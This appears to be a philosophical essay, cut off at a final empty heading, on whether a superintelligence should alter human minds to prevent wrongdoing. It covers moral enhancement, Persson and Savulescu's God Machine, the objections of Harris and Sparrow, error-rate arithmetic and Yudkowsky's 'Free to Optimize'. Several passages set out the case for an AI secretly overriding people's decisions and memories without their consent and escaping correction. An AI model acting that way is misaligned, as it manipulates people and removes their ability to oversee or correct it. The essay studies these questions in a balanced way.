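# Should a superintelligence alter human minds to make people good?

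## The question and the terms it needs

Moral enhancement is the deliberate improvement of a person's moral motives or moral judgement. Parents and teachers have always attempted it. In 2008, the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers on the idea, one by Thomas Douglas and the other by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. Philosophers have argued since then about whether drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection should also be used. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) found 85 publications on the question, published within six years, and complained that many overestimated what the science could achieve.

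A superintelligence, meaning a machine that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, would remove that complaint. No one has built one, but if it existed, it might be able to reliably change what people want, feel, decide or remember. The moral question of whether it should would remain.

Suppose a manager at an engineering firm is about to defraud its pension fund, which holds the savings of six hundred people. On Thursday she plans to sign a transfer that moves most of the money into a company she secretly owns. A superintelligence has seen the accounts and knows what she intends. It could block the decision, so that she no longer means to sign. It could strengthen her sympathy for the pensioners. It could edit her memory, for example by deleting her recollection of a smaller theft she got away with ten years ago. It could argue with her. Or it could let her sign and then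 face the audit, the trial and her former colleagues.

### What the machine would change

Blocking the decision changes only her conduct. Stronger sympathy changes her motives, and a good argument changes her judgement of what she owes the pensioners. Motives and judgement usually change together, so it makes sense to treat them as one target. The memory edit changes the remembered past she reasons from, which may in turn alter her motives. If the machine leaves her alone, any change in her has to come from her own experiences.

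*Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) says that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. A motive here is a mental or neural state that will cause someone to act if no other motive opposes it. Because the definition compares whole sets of motives, an enhancement may bring one worse motive along with several better ones. An alteration qualifies if one could reasonably expect the improvement beforehand, even if the results differ. The definition allows any means, including hard reflection and pills.

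Douglas is careful not to claim that the enhanced person will act better, since good motives sometimes misfire. The manager's case depends more on the converse, that a person can act better without having better motives. If the machine blocks her decision, the pension fund is safe and six hundred people are much better off, but she wants the money as much as before and her character hasn't improved. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, call this kind of intervention behaviour control. Their example is a treatment that makes psychopaths more fearful. It might well reduce the harm they do, but unless it also helps them to grasp moral reasons, it only makes them more cautious. *Rage against the authority machines* applies the same reasoning to rewards and punishments, which cannot by themselves make anyone a better moral agent. If the manager comes out of prison honest only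 because she dreads going back, her punishment has also only controlled her behaviour.

Some philosophers use the term more loosely. *Moral Neuroenhancement* (Earp, Douglas and Savulescu, 2017) applies it to the deliberate moral improvement of someone's character, motives or behaviour, and blocking the signature might qualify under that wording. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates protecting the victims from improving the wrongdoer, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

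Whether strengthening the manager's sympathy counts as enhancement depends on facts about her. Douglas points out that more sympathy may improve someone who feels little of it but not someone who is already overwhelmed by it. If the manager is raiding the fund to keep the factory open and save two hundred jobs, more sympathy might make her sign sooner. Douglas therefore builds his case on what he calls counter-moral emotions, such as racial aversion and the impulse to violence, which are bad motives in themselves or interfere with good ones. Reducing these emotions would sometimes count as an improvement under any plausible moral theory.

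The definition must also include judgement. *Rage against the authority machines* quotes Persson and Savulescu as saying that a moral enhancer must strengthen a person's disposition to try to do what she thinks she ought to do. If the manager has convinced herself that the firm is entitled to the money, such an enhancer would make her more determined to take it.

### Direct and indirect routes

A direct intervention, such as a drug, a brain stimulator or an edited memory, changes the brain or mind without working through the person's own reasoning. An indirect intervention, such as argument, teaching or therapy, works through the person's reasoning or practice. Blocking the manager's decision, raising her sympathy and editing her memory are all direct, while arguing with her is indirect. If the machine leaves her alone and she learns from the trial, she improves through her own reasoning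 without any intervention.

Talk therapy changes the brain, as direct interventions do. The legal scholar Hank Greely, whom Focquaert and Schermer quote, concludes that there is no qualitative difference between changing a criminal's brain with drugs or surgery, provided they are safe and effective, and changing it through punishment or cognitive therapy. Focquaert and Schermer think there is a qualitative difference, which lies in how much the person has to do herself. Deep brain stimulation, which delivers current through implanted electrodes, can stop a Parkinson's tremor without any effort from the patient. Cognitive behavioural therapy for anger depends on the patient's continued work. Because the change is gradual, she can notice what is happening to her, keep the parts she likes and stop if she dislikes the rest. Neurofeedback, in which people practise mental strategies while watching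 a display of their own brain activity, falls somewhere between the two.

This only partly answers Greely. Effortful methods leave more chances to refuse, but a slow, direct method with an off switch would leave many of the same chances.

An intervention that uses only words can also be direct. In *Autonomy and Enhancement*, Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) list brainwashing, psychological manipulation and deception among the standard violations of autonomy, and note that all of them work by interfering with a person's ability to reason and deliberate. If the superintelligence talked the manager out of the fraud with an invented story about a dying pensioner, it would bypass her reasoning as much as an electrode would.

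Schaefer (2015), in *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement*, uses the same two words in an incompatible way. He calls an enhancement direct when the enhancer has fixed in advance which beliefs, motives or actions it should produce, and indirect when it makes people more reliable at reaching correct moral conclusions without specifying what those are. School lessons that instil approved values are direct in his sense, even though they work by teaching. A pill that only sharpened the manager's reasoning would be indirect. His question about who settles the moral content is a good one, but it is separate from the question of route.

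### Autonomy and freedom

Autonomy means governing one's life by motives and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are authentically hers, from freedom, which concerns whether she can act on them. A locked door limits the manager's freedom but doesn't affect her autonomy. If someone planted a desire in her, she might lose some autonomy while remaining just as able to act on her desires.

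Philosophers dispute what makes a motive someone's own. In Harry Frankfurt's influential account, it depends on the structure of a person's will. She acts from her own desire if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her. Others, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, look at how she came to have the desire. Suppose the manager wakes on Thursday full of new sympathy for the pensioners, examines it and is glad to have it. The sympathy is hers by Frankfurt's test, but it may not be by a historical test, because a machine put it there overnight. The obvious worry about Frankfurt's test is that whatever can install the sympathy can presumably install the gladness too.

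Schaefer, Kahane and Savulescu say that on most accounts of autonomy, better reasoning tends to make people more autonomous. If they are right, an appeal to autonomy cannot rule out every direct intervention, since some might increase it. Douglas makes a similar reply to the charge that enhancement restricts freedom. He argues that damping a violent impulse weakens a brute mechanism and leaves the true self freer to act. But Douglas imagines someone who freely chooses the treatment, which the manager has not done.

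This dispute rests on an older one about whether a free choice requires that the person could have done otherwise. Determinism is the thesis that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything, including every decision. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody chooses freely, usually because they think freedom needs more than one open future. Compatibilists hold that freedom and determinism can both be true. Some compatibilists keep the requirement but interpret it modestly. On their reading, the manager could have done otherwise if she would have done otherwise had she wanted to. Others drop the requirement and ask whether the decision came about in the right way. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on whom Focquaert and Schermer rely, ask whether the person can recognise reasons and respond to them. An addict who would abstain if the price of the drug rose shows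 some of that capacity, and so does a manager who would put down the pen if an auditor walked in. A compatibilist of this kind can still object to a machine that blocks the manager's decision, on the ground that the decision no longer depends on the manager's own reasons. This objection does not require that the manager ever had more than one open future.

### Three kinds of consent

Medical ethics has a fairly strict rule about consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention in the body or private sphere of a capable adult is impermissible without her informed and voluntary consent, even if it would help her, even if others would benefit, and even if she had agreed several times before changing her mind. The rule allows an exception when third parties are in severe jeopardy. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether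 this exception covers the six hundred people who are about to lose their pensions.

Prior consent is agreement a person gives before the change. The manager would have given it if, last January, knowing her own weakness for money, she had authorised the machine to stop her. On Thursday she wants to withdraw the authorisation. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that people can always revoke consent to the use of their bodies, because such consent exists partly to protect bodily integrity. If that holds for minds too, her withdrawal ends the January agreement just when the machine would need it.

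Hypothetical consent is agreement a person would give if she were better informed or more reflective. Perhaps a manager would ask the machine to intervene if she had talked with the pensioners and thought it over. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch calls this kind of consent puzzling because it seems to make a moral difference in many cases, yet there are principled reasons to think it cannot. He responds by distinguishing two concerns that are both called autonomy. Roughly, sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, and nonalienation is having what happens in it fit one's own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent could matter to whether an intervention fits a person's commitments while doing little to satisfy her claim to the final say.

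Retrospective endorsement is approval that a person gives after she has been changed, and the difficulty is that the change may affect her judgement of it. Focquaert and Schermer retell the case of a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became euphoric after doctors implanted a brain stimulator. He bought several houses on mortgages, crashed new cars and began a relationship with a married woman. He denied that his personality had changed while the stimulator was on, but when it was off, his motor symptoms returned and he admitted that his judgement had been impaired. He would presumably have endorsed the change if someone had asked him while the stimulator was on. The case suggests that one should ask whether the intervention produced the later approval, though it doesn't make every such approval worthless.

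### The arguments on each side

The argument for intervening starts with the victims. If a superintelligence could save six hundred people's pensions by changing the one person about to steal them, but holds back, it ranks her claim to be left alone above their claim not to be robbed. Douglas's 2013 reply to the bioethicist John Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, cites the prevention of atrocities, which are a growing threat as people become able to harm more people at once. Persson and Savulescu apply the argument to the extreme case of *ultimate harm*, their term for an event that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever.

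Harris gives the best-known argument from freedom. He uses Milton's phrase *freedom to fall* to mean the ability to choose wrongly, and holds that people who lose this ability lose something that gives good conduct its value.

The argument from consent is that the manager's mind is hers, and a good result does not entitle anyone to alter it without her consent. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* goes further and argues that a technique that bypasses reasoning undermines self-determination even when the person has consented to it.

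Schaefer worries most about moral error. Whoever designs the improvement may be wrong about what is good, and a programme that brings most people round to one view removes the dissenters who might have pointed out the mistake. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so firmly fixed that no one can correct it later.

The final consideration is the worth of moral growth. A manager who comes to understand what she nearly did, by thinking about it or living with the consequences, has arrived at her better motives herself. Schaefer, following Socrates and Mill, holds that this sort of reasoning is good in itself, apart from the conduct it leads to.

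### Four questions for every case

The strength of these arguments depends partly on whether the machine can undo what it has done. If it blocks one signature, the manager can try again on Friday unless it blocks her again. If it raises her sympathy, it could later lower it to the old level, though by then she may not want it to. Deleting a memory is harder to undo, because she no longer knows that there is anything to restore. In each case we can ask what the intervention changes, how it makes the change, who consents to it, and whether anyone can undo it. The same questions apply to the God Machine, Savulescu and Persson's imagined computer that stops people from deciding to do grave wrong, and to the real drugs that some philosophers would give to whole populations in secret.

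## The God Machine, which stops people from deciding to do grave wrong

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) tell a story set in 2050. Engineers have learned to modify human embryos so that each neuron broadcasts its activity and responds to outside signals. A worldwide network carries the broadcasts to the God Machine, a computer that teaches and improves itself. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and it can change any of them within nanoseconds without the person noticing.

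The God Machine seldom intervenes. In the story, it waits until someone has formed an intention to murder and will inevitably act on it, then makes him change his mind. He feels revulsion at the thought of killing and attributes it to his moral education. The machine does not prevent small lies or infidelities. People know that it exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Vagena's *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (2018) presents the story in Greek.

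In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) restate the idea with slightly different timing. The machine acts when someone is about to decide to commit a grave wrong, or immediately after the decision, and makes the person either decide against it or forget it entirely.

The two versions also differ in which acts the machine prevents. In the 2012 version, the machine itself decides, and it prevents only acts that would send someone to prison, so the prisons close. It would stop the manager who is about to defraud her firm's pension fund. In the 2016 version, the machine prevents grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape, but allows petty theft and tax evasion. Stealing six hundred people's pensions falls somewhere between those two groups.

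If the machine does stop her, she will be as greedy as before, and Persson and Savulescu accept that this is not moral enhancement. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, treats this as a new admission, but it is already in the 2012 paper. His better complaint is about their 2008 call for compulsory moral enhancement on a scale that would *ensure* that nobody used weapons of mass destruction. Better motives make wrongdoing less likely, but they cannot ensure that nobody does wrong. The machine could, but by their own account it isn't moral enhancement. Their 2012 story uses both. By 2050 drugs and other methods have made nearly everyone more altruistic and more just, and the machine steps in where those methods fail.

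### The argument from victims

Persson and Savulescu never claim that the machine costs nothing. They hold that its interference with freedom is bad in itself, and argue from there:

1. Interfering with someone's freedom is bad, so it needs a justification.
2. Preventing something worse would justify it.
3. A murder, a rape or an act of torture is far worse for its victim than the loss of the ability to commit one is for anybody.
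4. So the machine may take that ability away.

On this argument, the machine ignores petty theft because the theft does too little harm to justify the interference. Hardly anyone disputes step 2 in general. The 2012 paper quotes John Stuart Mill's principle that society may use power over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, and notes that the law already forbids murder. The philosopher David DeGrazia, quoted by Specker and colleagues, adds that moral behaviour matters "independently of how free it is". For step 3, Persson and Savulescu say that any good in the freedom to commit atrocities is "vanishingly small" compared with the harm to the victims. They also think the would-be murderer is better off under the machine, since he changes his mind instead of serving a life sentence.

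Harris compares life under the machine to selling oneself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that it is more like entering a social contract. Laws restrict people too, and nobody calls the citizens of a decent state slaves. But they admit that the machine goes further than any law, because people can break a law and take the punishment but can't disobey the machine. They think the acts it prevents are horrible enough to justify this.

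The argument seems weakest between steps 2 and 4. The harm to the victim shows that someone should stop the murder, but not that they should do it by changing the murderer's mind. Savulescu and Persson ask whether there could be a more moral way to prevent harm than to make someone think differently, and they seem to expect the answer to be no. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, mentions in passing that a sedative gas could halt an assault. A machine that reads every mind on Earth could presumably also lock a door, jam a gun or warn the victim. Where one of these measures would save the same victim, the argument gives no reason to alter the offender's mind. It still applies to crimes that nothing else could stop, such as a killing by a parent alone with a child, and in those cases it is hard to reject.

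### Volunteers, children and the unwilling

In their 2012 paper, Savulescu and Persson also describe people who choose to connect themselves to the machine. They define autonomy as the ability to make well-grounded, reasoned decisions and act on them, and a decision to connect could be one of these. Their model is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song even though it lured sailors to their deaths. He blocked his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. When he begged, they did. Savulescu and Persson think the crew respected his autonomy by frustrating his strongest desire at the time, because he had given the order while thinking clearly and the song made him beg.

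Sparrow, who opposes the machine, accepts this much. At worst, he says, an earlier self tyrannises a later one, and people have a right, within limits, to do that to themselves. He adds that Ulysses could have restrained himself without advanced neuroscience by drinking wine until he couldn't stand.

The comparison fits the manager less well when she withdraws her January authorisation, because she may be as lucid on Thursday as she was in January and simply want the money more than she expected to. If any change of mind counts as a Siren song, nobody who connects to the machine can ever leave it. If only distorting influences count, the machine would presumably have to judge whether her greed is a distortion or just what she now wants.

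Savulescu and Persson would connect children to the machine without asking them. They argue that adults would physically restrain a child who was about to kill someone, and that moral education already shapes what children want. The machine would spare a child the stigma of a serious crime and would not otherwise interfere with childhood. Each person could choose whether to stay connected on reaching adulthood.

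That choice fits poorly with the machine's purpose, since those most eager to leave would include people planning crimes. Savulescu and Persson concede that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so abolishing serious crime would mean connecting some adults against their will. They expect the number to be small if moral enhancement is widespread. They accept that the machine would override these people's autonomy, but argue that the wellbeing and basic rights of everyone else outweigh it. Consent therefore plays no part in the argument for changing the people on whom the machine would have to act, which rests only on protecting their victims.

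### Freedom to fall

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, had argued that freedom is worth more than safety from wrongdoers. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God explains that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris takes this to mean that even God could not have made falling impossible and left people free. He places freedom entirely in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it. "There is no virtue in doing what you must," he writes. He accepts upbringing, education and wide reading as proven methods of moral improvement, but he objects to making wrongdoing impossible when people could instead be given reasons to refrain.

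Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, doubts that Milton's line helps Harris much. If "sufficient to have stood" means people are already good enough, it is false, and Harris himself says people often give in to temptation. If it means only that they have the capacity to be good, they may still need help using it.

Persson and Savulescu answer with a thought experiment adapted from a 1969 paper by Harry Frankfurt, which attacked the principle of alternate possibilities. That principle holds that a person acts freely and responsibly only if she could have acted otherwise. Suppose the manager's deputy discovers the fraud she is planning, and she offers him a share. He thinks about the pensioners, refuses the money and reports her. Unknown to him, his brain contains what Persson and Savulescu call a "freaky mechanism", which would have irresistibly made him decide to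 report her if he had been on the way to deciding to take the money. The mechanism does nothing, because he decides to report her without it.

He could not have decided to join the fraud. Yet he seems to deserve as much praise as an honest deputy with an ordinary brain, because he made the same decision for the same reasons. Persson and Savulescu conclude that praise depends on what actually led to a decision, not on what would have happened otherwise. The God Machine applies the same mechanism worldwide. If they are right, the machine takes no credit away from anyone who decides well without its help.

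This leaves out the people whom the machine does alter. The manager deserves no praise for putting down her pen, and she gets none in the thought experiment. But the 2012 paper says that she would credit her good upbringing, and nobody else could tell that the machine had intervened either. A man who decides against killing his brother might be virtuous, or the machine might have changed his mind a moment earlier. Someone could still deserve praise in such a world, but people would often have to guess who did.

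Timing also poses a puzzle, because the mechanism has to predict the deputy's decision before he makes it. If incompatibilists are right that nothing fixes a free decision in advance, the mechanism cannot predict a bad decision with certainty. It could still stop him from carrying out the decision, but by then he would already have been free to choose wrongly. Persson and Savulescu's 2016 machine can intervene either before or after a decision, so it would work in that case too, but only by letting people decide to do wrong and then stopping them from acting.

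### The locked room

Harris replies that the deputy is like the man John Locke imagined, who enjoys a conversation in a room he doesn't know is locked. The man stays voluntarily, but, as Locke says in a line Harris quotes, he "is not at liberty not to stay".

Persson and Savulescu say that the man still stays freely. His deliberation is the same whether the door is locked or open, so if he decides freely when it is open, he also decides freely when it is locked. They then suppose that he has no opinion about whether the door is locked. He could try it, but he freely refrains because he wants to stay anyway. They say it would be peculiar if whether he stays freely depended on something he freely declined to find out.

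Both sides seem to be right, but about different questions. A man can stay freely even if he is not free to leave, because the first depends on how he came to stay and the second on what would happen if he tried to leave. Persson and Savulescu need only the first to defend the claim that people can still deserve praise, whereas Harris mostly cares about the second. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* (Pugh, 2017) quotes Harris as saying, "I am talking about freedom, not the state of the soul of the agent."

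Harris also thinks that giving up the principle of alternate possibilities means giving up the principle that *ought* implies *can*, according to which nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Persson and Savulescu disagree. The deputy ought to report the fraud, and he can, even though he can't do anything else. They reconstruct Harris's argument as follows: if *ought* implies *can*, then determinism is false; if determinism is false, people have alternatives; so anyone who denies that people need alternatives must also deny that *ought* implies *can*. The argument is valid, but its first premise assumes that duty and determinism are incompatible, and Harris says elsewhere that some version of compatibilism is probably right. If *can* has the conditional sense that some compatibilists give it, the first premise fails.

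Harris's better arguments are about freedoms that people never use. In *Moral Blindness*, he imagines that the authorities have secretly cancelled your passport. You never try to travel, so no border guard ever turns you back, but your pride in the passport and the reassurance it gives you now rest on an illusion. Harris says it would be odd to think that no one has harmed you. He also imagines that the God Machine erases his command of Italian while he sleeps, and asks whether he has lost nothing if he dies without ever trying to speak it again. His third example concerns seriously ill people who hoard painkillers in case they want to end their lives. The machine swaps the pills for sugar. The patients die naturally without ever opening the bottle, but until then they lacked a power that they believed they had.

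These examples show that an unused freedom can be worth something, and that someone can take it away without its owner noticing. They do less to weaken the argument from victims, which starts from the premise that the machine takes a freedom away and depends on how much that freedom is worth. Each of Harris's examples involves a freedom to do something that is at least arguably permissible, and foreign travel and speaking Italian are clearly good. Persson and Savulescu deny that the right to autonomy includes a right to commit atrocities, so they can condemn the cancelled passport and still say that a man who can no longer torture has lost almost nothing. The painkillers example is harder for them, because people seriously disagree about whether anyone may end their own life, and a machine would have to either allow it or prevent it.

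Harris could answer that even the ability to torture has value, because without it nobody can be good. He writes that being good means choosing, on the basis of evidence and argument, not to do wrong. But the deputy did just that when he weighed the reasons and acted on them without the mechanism intervening. The machine also leaves people free to lie, cheat and commit petty theft, so they would still have plenty of wrongs to refuse and, as Persson and Savulescu note, to learn from.

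Harris insists that agents are essentially actors, and that decisions without effects are barren. Pugh's reading of this claim, which draws on Aristotle, gives Harris a better reply. On this reading, a good life consists in virtuous activity, which requires that a person's choices affect what happens. The deputy's choice did not, because the mechanism guaranteed that someone in his position would report the fraud. Even people who never consider murder would lose something, because their neighbours would be safe from them whatever they chose.

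Pugh thinks this is the most consistent version of Harris's objection, but he doesn't think it succeeds. Responsibility may require only that a person controls whether he or the machine is the author of the act, or even just that the act comes from his own responsiveness to reasons. Crime also takes away things that a flourishing life depends on, such as friends, wealth and health, and murder ends the victim's virtuous activity entirely. A machine that prevented crime might therefore let more people flourish.

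### Power that is never used

Sparrow's objection to the machine holds regardless of what anyone could have decided, because he thinks freedom is also a relation between people. He borrows the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody else has the power to interfere with one's life at will. Pettit imagines a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave does as he pleases, but most people would say he is unfree, because the master could stop him at any moment. The God Machine leaves the deputy alone in the same way. Since the techniques it uses against murderers would work against anyone's plans, Sparrow concludes that it takes away everyone's freedom altogether, even that of people who never do wrong.

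The objection doesn't depend on who is right about Frankfurt's example, because the alleged harm is the power itself, even when it is never used. Pugh discusses this as the republican version of the case against moral enhancement and credits it to Sparrow and Pettit, but doesn't adopt it himself.

Sparrow draws a related contrast with teaching. A teacher who wants a pupil to accept a moral rule must be ready to justify it, and the pupil may change the teacher's mind with a counterargument. The God Machine gives the manager no reasons, and she cannot argue with it because she doesn't know it has acted. On this view, it matters who changed her and how, even if a good teacher would eventually have left her brain in the same state.

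Pugh's own difficulty with objections from freedom is that they must treat freedom as valuable enough to outweigh the suffering of victims, but not so valuable that ordinary practices turn out to be seriously wrong. A naval prison once painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression, and violent confrontations fell. The paint affected the prisoners without their permission and without appealing to their reasoning. If bypassing someone's reasoning in this way destroys the basis of moral life, then the paint did so too. But if the paint was acceptable because it prevented injuries, the machine's defenders can appeal to the far greater injuries that it would prevent.

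A critic can reasonably answer that a pink cell wall and the God Machine differ in degree. A prisoner can see the wall, know that someone chose the colour, complain about it and resist its influence. He can do none of this with the machine. But a difference of degree can be weighed against other considerations, and the victims the machine would spare count heavily in its favour.

### Who decides what counts as grave

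Sparrow's comparison with the slave-owner depends on the owner's ability to interfere whenever he likes. A machine that could act only on a fixed list of crimes would not have that discretion. The concern would then be what is on the list and who can change it.

Harris doubts that any list would keep the machine within limits. A machine worth the name would have to think for itself, and it might reach monstrous conclusions. It might decide, for example, that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of such pleasure. Harris says people have made related interventions for centuries, often in the name of a god, as with female genital cutting. The engineered children would never know what they were missing. If the machine's defenders think that an unnoticed loss leaves people free, Harris asks how they could object to this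 one. They could answer that sight is worth having and the ability to murder isn't, but only if someone other than the machine judges which losses matter.

In *How to Be Good*, Harris had also asked how anyone would regulate, challenge or review the machine. Persson and Savulescu answer that an elected assembly would regularly review it and decide borderline cases. If people began to commit some permitted kind of act very often, the assembly would have a stronger case for preventing it. The assembly would presumably consider the pension fraud. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would always be forbidden, and others would always be permitted. If members of the assembly were about to decide to change the status of one of these acts, the machine would stop them. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that this limits democracy, but reply that democracy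 is not infallible, citing Hitler's rise in 1933.

The assembly partly answers Harris's question by putting people in charge of the doubtful cases, which the 2012 version left to the machine. But nobody can notice when the machine edits a mind, so the assembly would learn what the machine had done mainly from the machine's own records. The machine can also edit the members' minds, so a member who voted to keep the permanent lists could not tell whether the decision was her own.

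The people who write the permanent lists can be wrong, just as voters can. A ban on torturing innocent people seems safe enough to make permanent, but other bans that once looked safe were not. Until 1967, sex between men could be punished with prison in England and Wales, and men broke that law for as long as it existed. Under the 2012 rule, which prevents whatever would bring a prison sentence, a machine that took its list from the statute book would have stopped every one of them, and each would have believed that he had changed his own mind. If the list had been permanent, the assembly could not have corrected the mistake. The only protection Persson and Savulescu offer against this value lock-in is to limit the permanent lists to cases about which nobody could reasonably be wrong.

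Sparrow also sees a risk in the people who would build such a machine. He asks why, if human beings are too flawed to cope with their existing weapons, they should be trusted with a technology that controls motivation. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make people docile than to make them act for the right reasons. Strong democratic institutions might keep the technology under control, but a society with such institutions might be able to handle its dangers without the technology.

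### Can the machine change one intention and nothing else?

The story assumes that the machine can remove a murderous decision and leave the rest of the person alone. Young, in *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, questions whether that is intelligible, given how philosophers usually understand the relation between beliefs, desires and intentions. On a common view, a person's intention comes from what she wants and what she believes will get it. The manager intends to sign because she wants the money and believes the transfer will bring it. If the machine deletes the intention but leaves the desire and the belief, she still has the same reasons to form it again. If the machine keeps deleting it, she will be unable to sign a document she still wants to sign, and she'll notice that something is wrong.

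To make the change last, the machine would have to alter more. It might weaken her desire for the money, or make her falsely believe that the auditors are watching the account. If it made her forget the plan, as the 2016 version allows, she would still have a drawer full of forged papers to explain, and the machine might have to remove weeks of memories as well.

Savulescu and Persson's story suggests a reply. The would-be murderer feels revulsion, so perhaps the machine leaves the old motives as they were and adds a new one strong enough to outweigh them. This makes the story easier to believe, since people do sometimes recoil from a plan at the last moment. But the machine would then be changing motives after all, if only briefly, and would have to do so again whenever the temptation came back. Young argues that any technology for intervening directly in moral conduct has to overcome these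 objections, and the God Machine is only the clearest case.

### When the machine is wrong about someone

How much the machine has to alter a mind matters most when it picks the wrong person. As an invented example, suppose that people make 8 billion relevant decisions a day and 1 in 10 million is gravely wrong, which makes 800 grave wrongs a day. If the machine catches all of them but misreads 1 in a million of the innocent decisions, it will alter about 8,000 innocent people a day without their noticing, or ten for every murderer or torturer it stops.

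The cause is the rarity of grave wrongs. Innocent decisions outnumber them so heavily that even a tiny error rate produces more false alarms than real ones. The balance improves quickly as the machine gets more accurate:

| Innocent decisions misread (invented rates) | Innocent people altered per day | Grave wrongs prevented per day | Interventions that stop a real wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | about 8,000 | 800 | 9% |
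| 1 in 10 million | about 800 | 800 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 8 | 800 | 99% |

The machine could still be justified even on the figures in the top row. If a false alarm makes someone drop an idle thought, then preventing 800 atrocities seems worth 8,000 dropped thoughts. The harm is greater if Young is right about how much the machine would have to alter. It also depends on what the innocent person was about to do. Suppose a nurse is about to give a dying man a large but lawful dose of morphine. The machine mistakes this for murder, and she decides against it. He spends the night in pain, and neither of them ever learns why, so they can't appeal as a wrongly convicted prisoner could.

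The objection from numbers mostly fails against a near-perfect predictor. The machine in the 2012 story is such a predictor, since it acts only when the crime has become inevitable, and a superintelligence might come close. People would still want to know how accurate the machine was, but they could not check once it was running, because nobody can confirm that a prevented crime would otherwise have happened. They would have to test the machine beforehand by letting it predict without intervening. If observers followed 3 billion innocent decisions and found no false alarms, they could be about 95 per cent confident that the rate of false alarms was below 1 in a billion. At the invented rates, this test would take nine hours, during which the machine would predict about 300 grave wrongs and let them all happen.

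Such a test would measure only how well the machine predicts what people will do, so it would not reveal a mistake in the list of forbidden acts. If the list counted the nurse's injection as murder, a machine that predicted perfectly would stop her every time.

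## Yudkowsky's proposal to improve the world's rules before altering people

The God Machine protects victims by changing what people decide. A superintelligence could instead leave minds alone and change the world in which people act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of superintelligence, suggests this in *Free to Optimize*, part of a series he collected in January 2009 on what would make a future worth living in. The essay is about help rather than wrongdoing, and it describes how a very powerful helper can take over someone's life without altering her mind.

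### The machine that hands you $250

An AI studies your mind and circumstances and forecasts that you will earn $999,750 if it leaves you alone. It wants you to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives you $250 and goes away. You then earn $999,750, as it forecast.

You were going to be a millionaire however hard you worked, even though by a simple count you made 99.975 per cent of the money yourself. If you had been going to do nothing, the AI would have forecast that too and given you the whole million.

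Now suppose a different AI gives you $1,000,000 outright and leaves you to earn what you can. You finish with $1,999,750. This AI has given you four thousand times as much, yet Yudkowsky argues that it has interfered less, because every dollar you earn is a dollar you would not otherwise have had. The difference shows up when we vary what you would earn:

| What you would earn yourself | Total if the AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if the AI gives you $1,000,000 outright |
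|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

If the AI tops you up to a million, your own work changes your total only when it takes you past a million. So this AI decides how your life goes only within the range of outcomes it cares about.

Yudkowsky considers the objection that once the AI has handed over the $250 and left, you will have only $250 if you stop working, so the million seems to depend on you after all. He answers with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which a near-perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box and leave a smaller prize behind. He would take only the closed box, because he treats his decision as settling what the predictor has already done. By the same reasoning, if you had decided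 to slack off, the AI would have given you a million. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the example doesn't depend on it. If your upbringing had made you lazier, the AI would have seen that before it paid you anything, and you would still have ended up with the million.

Yudkowsky then changes the AI's reason without changing what it does. Suppose it gives you $1,000,000 outright because it wants you to finish with exactly $1,999,750. If you were going to earn less, it would have given you more. Your work again makes no difference to your final total, although the AI has done the same thing as the generous one. One voice in the essay finds this alarming, since it is hard to see how a machine could help people who care about the details of its reasoning. Yudkowsky replies that whether those details matter depends on the problem. Someone trying to cure cancer should not care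 who finds the cure, but people do care who directs their own lives.

A reader put it more simply: ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Another added that outcomes should differ in proportion to differences in what you did. By that test, the God Machine determines a great deal, because the would-be murderer's brother survives however the would-be murderer deliberates. The test is close to Pugh's Aristotelian reading of Harris, on which a good life requires choices that affect what happens.

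The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether two people in identical brain states could have different amounts of what Yudkowsky calls fun. Yudkowsky said they could, because he used "fun" to mean what is worth having, and a man in love with a real person has something that a man deceived by an unconscious puppet lacks. Harris's example of the secretly cancelled passport relies on the same judgement. Anyone who thinks that only experiences matter will reject both examples.

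### Rules like gravity

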